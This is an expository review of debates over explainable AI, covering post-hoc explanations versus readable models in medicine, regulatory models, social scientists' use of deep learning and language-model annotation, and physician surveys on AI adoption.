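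Rudin's second premise is that nobody should rely on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matches the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which. Even a perfect match would not prove that the explanation uses the same variables as the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an explanation based on race could match the score closely even if the score never used race.

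Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer that every technology can fail and that users can learn to allow for its faults. They add that significance testing should not be abandoned just because researchers often misuse p-values. This argument is stronger for explanations used by developers, who can run many checks, than for those used by a doctor treating one patient.

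Rudin also argues that black boxes make human error more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype each one independently 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. This counts against long questionnaires more than against deep networks, since X-rays are not typed in by hand. Her related point about outside information does apply to deep networks. A radiologist who knows that a patient has an old scar cannot tell whether the network has already allowed for it, and so doesn't know how far to adjust its score.

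Rudin, a leading supporter of readable models, proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would prohibit black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker one would make developers report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. Neither rule would ban a deep network that was more accurate than the readable alternatives. Rudin accepts that the stricter rule, if applied too broadly, could reduce companies' participation and keep useful products off the market, because it is hard to charge for each prediction from a formula that anyone can copy.

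### The comparison with drugs

Opponents of explanation requirements point out that medicine already uses treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Medical theory is much less complete than the well-tested theory engineers can use to justify the design of a bridge.

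A convincing medical theory can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrence, but clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The investigators stopped the trial early because these participants had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. On this view, a good trial is much stronger evidence that something works than a good explanation is.

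Opponents of requiring explanations also argue that doctors' own judgement is often opaque, for example when they adjust a treatment for a patient who differs from those in the trials. They add that a less accurate model harms patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. They conclude that regulators should approve each system for specific tasks, based on trials comparing it with standard care, and keep checking its performance afterwards.

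Cinà and colleagues dispute the comparison. They point out that only trained specialists may operate a radiography machine, because someone has to recognise when it fails. But this example doesn't show that each output of a network must be explained. A radiographer knows in general how the machine produces images, and good documentation could give users similar knowledge of a network without explaining any single output. Cinà and colleagues also argue that medicine should not be content with unexplained treatments, because doctors use them for lack of anything better understood and would be better off knowing why they work.

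Cinà and colleagues argue that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative of ordinary patients, and that explanation tools could help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They don't want explanations to replace trials, and they call the choice between the two a false dichotomy.

Networks also differ from drugs in that a drug has the same composition in every hospital, while a network's inputs change with the equipment and local practice. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists similar cases. One system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital processes, almost regardless of the X-ray, and surgeons' skin markings influenced the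 output of a melanoma detection system.

Testing a neural network in a hospital with different equipment may show that its accuracy drops, but not why. An explanation may suggest the cause, but it can't show how many patients the fault affects. Petersen and colleagues therefore recommend both transparent models and extensive testing on unfamiliar data.

Some philosophers argue that a less accurate model may help more patients if it is easier to interpret. Suppose a black-box model would find ten extra cancers per thousand patients if doctors always followed it, and a readable model would find eight. If doctors followed the black box half the time, they would find five extra cancers, but if they followed the readable model three-quarters of the time, they would find six. The argument holds only if doctors are more willing to follow readable models and are right to be, which only evidence about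 their behaviour can establish.

### Whether explanations give false assurance

One argument against requiring explanations is that an explanation of a single case can give false assurance. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explanation tools can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. But a user who sees an explanation for one patient often cannot tell whether it makes sense, and falls back on intuition. If the explanation looks reasonable, the user becomes more confident despite learning little about whether the prediction is right. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation.

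Heat maps show the problem most clearly, since a map can highlight the right organ without faithfully showing how the network reached its answer. In Rudin's example, the map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a flute. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the similarity. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that users think they understand the black box better when they do not.

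Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because each input in a patient's record has a clear meaning. If an explanation tool names body mass index and blood glucose as the main reasons for a risk score, a doctor can judge whether those reasons are sensible and compare them with other test results. She might reject the prediction if she sees that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. However, she can confirm only that the patient's glucose is high, not that the model used it.

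There is little direct evidence on whether explanations improve care. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that few prospective studies have tested whether they improve diagnostic accuracy or treatment decisions. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* recommends comparing heat maps with experts' markings of lesions and checking that the maps stay stable when the image changes slightly. It says explanations may support prospective validation but should never replace it. Cinà and colleagues agree, so the remaining dispute is whether a well-validated model should also have to be explainable.

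Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed the published ethical arguments and found no clear agreement on whether medical decision support needs either post-hoc explanations or readable models. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) argue that a complete description of a complex algorithm may be too unwieldy for anyone to understand. The EU Court of Justice raised the same objection to step-by-step accounts of credit scoring.

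### Consent, challenges and errors that trials miss

Defenders of explanation also appeal to patients' right to make their own decisions. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, assume that AI systems will become more accurate and reliable than doctors. Doctors would then have a professional duty, other things being equal, to follow the systems' advice. But if the systems are black boxes, a doctor cannot give the patient the reasons for it, and the patient cannot weigh those reasons against her own values.

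A patient can consent to lithium if she knows its benefits, risks and alternatives, even though nobody can tell her exactly how it works. Similarly, she could consent to follow a network's advice if she knew how often it was right for people like her. She would also need to know what the network was designed to achieve. If it ranks treatments by expected survival and she cares more about staying independent, its advice may be wrong for her even if its predictions are accurate. She could learn this from plain documentation, but perhaps not from a list of influential variables. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. The need for consent may therefore justify a duty to inform patients, but today's explanation tools would not fulfil that duty.

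The case for explanation is stronger when someone wants to challenge a decision. A patient placed low on a hospital waiting list gains little from hearing that the software is right 95 per cent of the time, because she wants to know whether she is in the other 5 per cent. Validation lets a regulator hold the hospital to account for the system as a whole, but gives her nothing specific to dispute. A list of the facts that counted against her might reveal that one of them is false. A counterfactual of the kind the EU Court of Justice suggested, showing what change in her data would have altered the decision, can also help. Rudin objects that the smallest such change may differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual doesn't show how to account for facts the model didn't have.

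Explanations might also reveal errors that trials miss. In a trial of 2,000 patients, of whom 20 were pregnant, a network could misjudge all 20 and the overall result would hardly change. The investigators could analyse pregnant patients separately, but only if they thought to do so, and they would learn little from only 20 people. With a readable model, an expert can look through the risk curves for anything surprising without guessing in advance where the problem is.

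Even a readable model can be hard to check fully if it is large. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In their paper, they looked only at the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. A dangerous pattern that affected none of the three could have gone unnoticed.

### A formal model of regulation

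Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use economic theory to compare a ban on complex models with a requirement to explain them. In their model, a firm builds a prediction function and a regulator with different aims sets the rules. For example, a lender may want only accurate predictions of who will repay, while the regulator also wants similar approval rates across ethnic groups. The regulator cannot understand the whole function and sees only a simple summary of it.

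The summary is a linear regression of the function's predictions on a few chosen variables. The regulator can dictate the coefficients, and the firm complies but does what it prefers with everything the summary leaves out. Alternatively, the regulator can allow only simple linear models, which it can control completely but which predict less well.

Let *f* be the function the firm would choose and *g* the one the regulator would choose. When the two disagree about the right prediction for the same person, the regulator does better by allowing a complex model with a required summary if

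min E[(f(x) − g(x) − b·x_S)²] < min E[(g(x) − c·x_T)²]

Here E is the average over all people, x_S the variables in the summary and x_T those in the simple model. Each minimum is over the coefficients, b or c. The left side measures the disagreement that the firm can keep out of the summary, and the right side measures how far the best simple model falls short of what the regulator wants. If that shortfall is 10 units, the regulator should allow a complex model when the hidden disagreement is 2 units and insist on a simple one when it is 15.

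The result also shows which variables to put in the summary. General-purpose explanation tools report the variables that best describe the predictions overall, but Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should choose those that best account for the difference between *f* and *g*. Suppose a manager scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their CV has gaps, and the company worries that penalising gaps disadvantages women. If degrees explain more of the variation in scores, a general-purpose summary will report on degrees and leave the manager free to penalise gaps, so the company should use a targeted summary that reports on gaps instead.

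The test used about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables, and a hypothetical regulator. The complex model used boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, so it was a black box but not a deep network. Each summary used five variables. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85 per cent predicted chance of repaying.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants (percentage points) | Mean squared error of the predictions |
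|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general-purpose summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | About 0 | 0.1031 |

Complex models with either summary were fairer and more accurate than the simple ones, but the lender still lost some accuracy compared with having no rule. An explanation requirement could therefore discourage firms from using complex models compared with no regulation, but encourage their use compared with a ban.

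Blattner and colleagues also apply the theory to a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool from a vendor whose patients differ from its own. If the same symptoms imply the same risk in both places, a flexible model can predict risk correctly for every type of patient, so the hospital and the vendor would want the same model. If the vendor had to leave out a variable, such as a diagnosed heart condition, the best simple model would depend on the mix of patients, and the two would prefer different models. The argument depends on having plenty of data and on the vendor's patients including every type the hospital sees.

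The pneumonia case differs from that example because the same symptoms did not imply the same risk. The network predicted deaths under the usual care, while doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know the risk without that care. A targeted summary could have exposed the difference, but only if it included the right variables. The regulator in the theory knows where its aims and the firm's differ, whereas the researchers in the 1990s learned about asthma only from a readable model and didn't know about chest pain.

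## Why social scientists hesitate, and where they use deep learning

A hospital can use an accurate prediction without knowing why it is right, but social scientists usually can't, because they do research to find explanations. A sociologist who wants to know why some children leave school early can't learn this from a deep network's predictions of which ones will leave, however accurate they are.

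As Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) describe in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, social scientists generally take explanation to mean finding causal mechanisms that people can interpret. They fit a regression and check whether a particular coefficient is statistically significant and has the sign the theory predicts, but they rarely check how well the theory predicts outcomes. A coefficient is a variable's weight in the regression, such as the difference in earnings that goes with one more year of school when the other variables stay the same. A deep network has no single weight for schooling, so a researcher who works this way has no coefficient to test.

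The psychologists Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* that this habit has left their field with intricate theories that have little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. One reason is that researchers judge a model on the same data they fitted it to. With 20 weak predictors and a sample of 50 people, a regression will on average appear to account for 45 per cent of the variation in the outcome, but it will account for only 2 per cent in new people. Yarkoni and Westfall want psychologists to put prediction first more often, partly because they expect this to lead to better explanations. Hofman and colleagues see prediction and explanation as complementary and would like researchers to pursue both.

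### Why a faithful explanation can give the wrong effect

Predicting an outcome is a different task from estimating the effect of changing something. Suppose a school offers tutoring that raises a pupil's grade by 5 points. Most pupils who enrol are struggling. Without tutoring, the enrolled pupils would average 50, but with it they average 55. The other pupils average 70. A network whose only input is enrolment will learn to predict 55 for pupils who enrol and 70 for those who don't. These are the most accurate predictions possible from that input, but the prediction for tutored pupils is 15 points lower even though tutoring raised their grades by 5.

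A faithful feature attribution would show that enrolling in tutoring lowers the network's predicted grade by 15 points compared with not enrolling. A head teacher who mistook this for the effect of tutoring might cancel a programme that works. The old pneumonia models were similarly misleading about asthma.

Replacing the network with a readable model would not help. A linear regression on enrolment alone would have a coefficient of −15, which is easy to read but could be mistaken for the effect of enrolling. The school needs information about how pupils came to enrol. If only earlier grades influenced enrolment, adding those grades to the model would reveal the 5-point gain. The school could also allocate places by lottery, so that the two groups started out alike on average.

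Lundberg, Brand and Jeon (2022), in *Researcher reasoning meets computational capacity*, call the comfort that social scientists take in regression coefficients "often misplaced". A coefficient is a causal effect only under further assumptions, which running the regression does not test. In his slides *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, Watts similarly writes that social scientists often judge explanations by their plausibility, and that ease of interpretation is a poor guide to whether a claim is causal. He thinks anyone who cares about causes should test for them directly, but he still finds interpretable models useful for building intuition and refining hypotheses.

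Del Giudice (2024) describes a related mistake, the *prediction-explanation fallacy*, in which researchers treat a model built for prediction as an explanation of the phenomenon without considering the tradeoffs made to improve its predictions. Many prediction methods are designed to reduce the weight of some variables or drop them, because a simplified model is less likely to fit the noise in a sample. If two variables carry much the same information, the method may keep one and discard the other almost by chance. A variable may also look important just because researchers measured it more precisely than the rest. Networks with more weights than training examples can avoid some of these distortions, but they are too complicated to serve as explanations.

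Del Giudice's main example is research on sex differences in the brain. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five types of model, none of them a deep network, to predict a person's sex from the volumes of brain regions. The models were right for 86 to 90 per cent of people, but they differed considerably in which regions mattered most. The researchers took this as evidence that typical male and female brains do not exist. Del Giudice replies that equally accurate models can rely on different regions even if the underlying differences are perfectly stable. Some of the disagreement between the models may instead have come from the second set of prediction models that the researchers used to work out which regions mattered, because those can be unstable too.

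Rudin expects that when many models fit a dataset about equally well, one of them will be readable. That helps a hospital that needs one good model, but it doesn't help a scientist much, because other models that fit the data may contradict the readable one. Explanation tools don't show which account is right either. Del Giudice points out that they typically explain how a model behaves, not the phenomenon it was trained on.

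### What complex models gain on survey data

Social scientists might still accept an opaque model if it predicted much better than a regression. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a study of families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children and visited the families' homes, collecting 12,942 variables on 4,242 families by the time the children were nine.

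The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams could train their models on the outcomes of half the families. The organisers withheld the other outcomes and used some of them for the final test, so nobody could do well by fitting noise in the training data. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used complex machine-learning methods.

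The organisers scored each set of predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average outcome in the training data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

The organisers also built a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This regression did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams got mostly the same families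 wrong.

On this dataset, a sociologist who replaced a readable regression with a complex model would have gained very little. That could explain why few do so, even if nobody minded the opacity. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether any improvement justifies building, testing and understanding a complex model.

The Challenge covered only six outcomes in one study, and about 2,100 training families is few for training a deep network. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores for yes-or-no outcomes are also hard to compare because the events differed in frequency. For example, only 6 per cent of the training families had been evicted. The results also don't show whether a better model could have predicted more accurately from the same variables. Hofman and colleagues distinguish outcomes that depend on measurable traits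 from outcomes that depend mostly on luck, which even a perfect model would predict badly.

Deep learning has more to offer when the data are not already in a table. *Large language models predict cognition and education* describes models that used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and educational attainment about as well as genetic data did, or better. A regression could not have used the essays until someone turned them into numbers. According to the paper, however, prediction alone does not show why the essays and the outcomes are related.

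### Measuring concepts in text and images

Social scientists have adopted deep networks most readily for measurement, where the explanation does not have to come from the network. Lundberg and colleagues describe how a researcher defines some categories, labels a random sample by hand, trains a model to label the rest, and then uses the labels in an ordinary analysis. In a study they cite, Cantú (2019) examined 53,249 images of vote tally sheets from a Mexican election. He and his team labelled 900 of them according to whether someone had altered the figures, then used a deep network to extend the labels to the full set. To estimate how much fraud there had been, Cantú needed the network to recognise altered sheets reliably, but he didn't need to know how it did so.

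Large language models have made this kind of work much easier. A researcher can now give a model a codebook, the written rules that human coders would follow, and ask it to label each text without training it first. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen models, 165 crowd workers and the three authors used the same codebooks. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other. These models also tended to disagree on the texts that divided the authors.

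Language models still do poorly on harder tasks. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) compares models on many political datasets. GPT-5.5 scored above 0.95 out of 1 on all three measures when sorting protest reports into seven forms of protest. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below 0.5 on all three when sorting texts from several domains into eight topics.

A very accurate model can lead to a false conclusion if its errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose 20 per cent of the posts by supporters of each of two parties are hostile. A network labels party A's posts perfectly but wrongly marks another 8 per cent of party B's posts as hostile, because it mistakes the slang of B's supporters for insults. If each party's supporters wrote half the posts, the network is 96 per cent accurate. A researcher who trusts it will report that 28 per cent of the posts by B's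 supporters are hostile, compared with 20 per cent for A's, when the true rates are equal.

Hand-coding a random sample can correct this without anyone finding out why the network made the mistake. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

corrected share = network's share in all posts + (human share − network's share in the sample)

The network marks 28 per cent of all party B's posts as hostile. If it also marks 28 per cent of the sample as hostile but the coders mark 20 per cent, the researcher subtracts the 8-point excess. The corrected share is 20 per cent, and the false difference disappears. The researcher has to choose the sample at random, or at least know each post's chance of selection. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami and colleagues extended the idea to regressions and called the method design-based supervised learning. They found little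 bias across 18 tasks. According to *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), the method works even with labels from an inaccurate model. With only 25 hand labels, its confidence intervals contained the true value more than 86 per cent of the time on every task; the usual target is 95 per cent.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected labels lead to wrong conclusions. They tested 18 models on 37 coding tasks from published studies. For 2,361 hypotheses, they ran the same regressions with human labels and with the models' labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. The table gives the error rates for a large model, a small model, and labels chosen at random.

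| Source of labels | False effect found, where there was none | True effect missed | True effect found with the wrong sign | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true effect. On one task, even a model with an accuracy of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors were most common for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where changing a few labels can move a result across it.

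These figures come from models that are now well behind the best. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct. They removed texts on which coders disagreed, but many of their tasks had only one coder per text, so some of the "errors" may be on texts that two careful people would read differently. However, they found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how risky it was. Newer work suggests the problem persists. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, show with three datasets that the choice of labelling method can reverse the sign of a coefficient. The agreement that Nakamura and colleagues found does not guarantee that the remaining disagreements are spread evenly across the groups a researcher wants to compare.

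The corrections also make the estimates less precise, because they depend on a small hand-coded sample. Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using just 100 hand labels and no model kept false positives to around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for human and model labels combined without a correction. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that combining several models before the correction recovers much of the lost precision.

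A dishonest researcher could exploit the flexibility of these models. Baumann and colleagues tested hypotheses with no true effect and, for 94 per cent of them, found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant result. They therefore want researchers to register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call for researchers to publish their code, prompts, codebooks, training data and trained models. They also prefer models whose weights anyone can download, because a company may change or withdraw a model that it runs itself. These measures are all transparency in the broad sense, but they do not require anyone to explain why a model gave a particular label.

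Human coders have never had to meet that requirement either. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera observe that two trained coders with the same codebook will produce different labels, and that the same coder would probably label some texts differently a year later. The remedy is often a clearer codebook. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague one increased agreement among people and between people and models. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use a model's errors to find weak definitions in the codebook, which the researcher then revises and tests on new texts. This helps the researcher explain the concept more clearly but doesn't make the network any less opaque.

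### Adjusting for other causes

Deep networks can also help to estimate effects if the researcher uses them only for the intermediate predictions. Lundberg and colleagues describe a simple method that works with any prediction model. In the tutoring example, the researcher would train a model to predict grades from enrolment, earlier grades, family income and anything else that affects both enrolment and results. She would then predict every pupil's grade twice, once as if the pupil had enrolled and once as if not, and average the differences. This average is a single number that is as easy to interpret as a coefficient.

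Errors in this method's predictions carry over into the estimated effect. Chernozhukov and colleagues developed a more robust approach, called double or debiased machine learning, which uses two models. One predicts each pupil's grade from her background, and the other predicts her chance of enrolling. The researcher then checks whether pupils who enrolled more than predicted also scored higher than predicted.

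Suppose a pupil's background gives her a predicted 60 per cent chance of enrolling and a predicted grade of 52. She enrols and scores 54. Her enrolment is 0.4 above the prediction (1 − 0.6) and her grade is 2 points above, and 2 / 0.4 = 5, which is the true effect. A pupil with the same background who doesn't enrol scores 49. Her enrolment is 0.6 below the prediction and her grade is 3 points below, which also gives 5. Real grades also vary for other reasons, so the researcher fits a line through the differences for all pupils. Each pupil's predictions have to come from models trained on other pupils, because otherwise they would partly reproduce her own result.

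Nobody needs to know how either model reaches its predictions, but the researcher has to defend the assumption that the background variables cover every important reason why pupils who enrol would have scored differently anyway. If ambitious parents both push their children to enrol and help them with homework, and the data don't measure ambition, the estimate will be wrong. A saliency map or a list of influential variables wouldn't reveal this, because the models had no data on ambition. Pupils with similar backgrounds must also include some who enrol and some who don't, or there is nobody to compare.

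Researchers can use a collection of decision trees or a regression with automatic variable selection in the same role as a deep network, and with ordinary survey data they may have little reason to choose the network.

### Generating hypotheses

Social scientists can also use a network to find ideas that they then test by other means. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a deep network to predict the decision from the defendant's police photograph alone. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions, so something in the faces seemed to matter.

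To find out what, they used a second network to generate pairs of artificial faces that looked alike but for which the first network predicted different chances of jail. People then looked at the pairs and described the differences in their own words. Their descriptions suggested that judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed and those who had fuller faces. Other people rated real photographs for these two features, and the ratings helped predict judges' decisions even after accounting for race, other demographic traits and known findings in psychology.

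The pairs of faces work as a post-hoc explanation, but their faithfulness matters less here because the evidence comes from the later test on real photographs. If the pairs had suggested a feature that the network didn't use, the ratings of those photographs would probably have shown no link with the judges' decisions, and the researchers would have lost some time. That test still shows only an association, since well-groomed defendants may also differ in ways that a judge notices in court and the data leave out. An experiment that varied only the photograph would come closer to showing a cause.

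Del Giudice sees a similar use for prediction models in brain research. In one study he describes, some regions helped a model tell men's brains from women's, even though a standard analysis found no sex difference in those regions. He suggests studying these regions further, because the model may have detected a combination of features that the simpler analysis could not.

### Other reasons for slow uptake

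There are few firm counts of how often social science journals publish deep learning. Lundberg and colleagues wrote in 2022 that machine learning of any kind had appeared infrequently, but they selected instructive examples from leading journals of sociology, political science and economics from 2016 to 2021 rather than counting every case. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as coders or advised on their use. Of these, 85 recommended the models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 did so without addressing validation. Because these are methods papers, the researchers who wrote them are probably keener on language models than most social scientists.

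Opacity is only one possible reason for slow uptake. Lundberg and colleagues mention it alongside the time needed to learn new methods and the belief that social science should start from theory instead of data. They think the methods are quickly becoming easier to learn as free software and teaching material improve. They also reject the contrast between theory and data, because a researcher still has to decide what to measure and defend the assumptions behind an estimate.

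Small samples are probably a stronger reason in fields such as psychology. A regression with 20 predictors can badly overfit data from 50 people, and a network with millions of weights risks the same problem, although very large networks sometimes avoid it. Larger samples cost money, and many subjects, such as countries or wars, are limited in number. Researchers in these fields would gain little from training a deep network on their own data, even if it came with a perfect explanation.

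The spread of language models offers a rough way to separate the effect of opacity from the effect of the work that training requires. Language models are at least as opaque as earlier text classifiers, and researchers cannot even inspect the weights of the proprietary ones. Yet more than 80 per cent of the studies that Baumann and colleagues reviewed tested OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. With these models, researchers no longer had to label thousands of texts and train a network first. If opacity had been the main obstacle to using deep networks for measurement, language models should have met more resistance than the older classifiers, not less. The comparison is imperfect, because language models were also more accurate on many tasks and received enormous publicity. It also does not apply to studies that estimate effects, where even an easy-to-use model cannot supply the causal argument.

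## What practitioners say and how widely models are used

American doctors have adopted language models quickly, although many tell researchers they need to understand a model before they can trust it. Their answers vary a great deal with the wording of the question, and most of these doctors don't decide what software their hospital buys.

### What doctors say would make them use AI

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It reports that 81 per cent were aware of AI in their practice or used it, including 72 per cent who used at least one of 17 listed applications and 9 per cent who weren't sure which ones their practice offered. In the report's opening summary, however, the association writes that over 80 per cent "currently use" AI, double the share in 2023. The share who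 named an application they used rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2024 and 72 per cent in 2026.

Doctors use AI mostly for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 per cent, three times the share in 2024. Between 28 and 30 per cent of doctors used AI to write care plans and progress notes, to document visits and billing codes, or to summarise charts. Only 17 per cent used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 per cent in 2024. These figures cover doctors in all specialties, some of whom have little need for diagnostic software.

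The physicians also rated 21 factors that might help them adopt AI. Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, was important to 88 per cent, and assurances about data privacy were important to 86 per cent. Other factors near the top were a channel for reporting problems, coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance, and integration with the hospital's record software. The association also asked doctors to rank seven regulatory measures by how much they would increase trust and adoption. Clear liability rules had the best average rank, and 31 per cent of doctors ranked them first. Monitoring of products already on the market came second, and more oversight of AI devices by bodies such as the FDA came third.

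The 2026 report gives scores for only a few of the 21 factors, and explainability is not among them. The seven regulatory measures that doctors could rank did not include a duty to explain. The results therefore don't show that doctors care about safety, privacy and lawsuits but not about explanations.

The American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) gives the scores for all 21 factors in the previous survey, which 1,183 physicians answered in November 2024. Understanding a model's inputs and outputs, "also known as a 'white box' or explainable AI model", was important to 58 per cent, down from 62 per cent in 2023, and ranked 18th. Integration with record software scored 84 per cent, malpractice cover 83 per cent and independent validation 82 per cent. The only factors below explainability were whether the tool was the standard of care,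 whether local leaders recommended it and whether other physicians used it. The 2026 list also had 21 factors, so it probably included explainability, but the score may have changed.

The same doctors seemed keener on explanations when asked what information would help them understand an AI tool's capabilities. Seventy-seven per cent said that "clear information & references to help explain how AI decisions were made" would be useful, which tied for fourth among 15 kinds of information, ahead of performance and validation figures at 73 per cent. Doctors may want an explanation without making it a condition of use. Some may also not know the term "white box", or may have taken "references" to mean citations to medical research.

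The rankings also depend on which options the survey offers. In 2024 the doctors ranked only five regulatory measures, and 47 per cent put increased oversight of AI devices first. Liability rules weren't on that list, but they ranked first when the association added them in 2026.

### What clinicians say about explanation when asked directly

Explanation gets much more support in studies that focus on trust. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments, for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. All called transparency important or very important, and 79 per cent agreed that understanding a model's outputs increases their trust. Only 47 per cent agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

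The last two figures measure different things, so the 32-point gap between them may not mean, as Darla and colleagues infer, that trust depends on transparency. A clinician might doubt AI because the data it works from are poor, as several of their interviewees did. One emergency physician complained about the amount of "garbage" in recorded vital signs. An explanation might reveal a wrong blood pressure reading, but it wouldn't make the records more accurate.

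The sample was also small and self-selected. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, flyers, meetings and word of mouth, so clinicians with strong views about AI were probably more likely to take part. Only 22 of the 57 participants had used AI in clinical practice. Of these, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier, 12 named lack of trust in the recommendations and seven named disruption to their work.

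Clinicians may call transparency important on a questionnaire but still be willing to use a model without it if the model works well. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, asked 26 radiologists and 20 trainees from hospitals in one city about both. Of the 46, 42 said explainability was necessary for trust, but most also said that a model without explanations could still enter their workflow if it consistently performed as well as radiologists.

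These answers may be consistent, since a radiologist can use a model she doesn't fully trust and check its results herself. They suggest that explainability can be necessary for trusting a model without being necessary for using it. In judging a model's outputs, the radiologists put its performance first, its confidence in the result second and the quality of its explanations third. About three-quarters considered it crucial to test a model at other sites and on new patients. These results only partly support Ketabi and colleagues' opening claim that the lack of explainability is a key reason why radiologists have not widely accepted these models.

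Australian intensive-care staff also put accuracy first. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The researchers showed them real cases in which the prediction was correct but two explanation methods gave different reasons for it. This disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, because they would examine the patient anyway. One nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great".

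### When clinicians want an explanation

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when a tool is new, and matter less as clinicians get to know it or gain expertise. Some interviewees thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff, who can judge a patient's condition for themselves. Others said the need depends on the decision. Assigning a bed calls for little explanation, but telling pneumonia from another lung disease may call for a lot.

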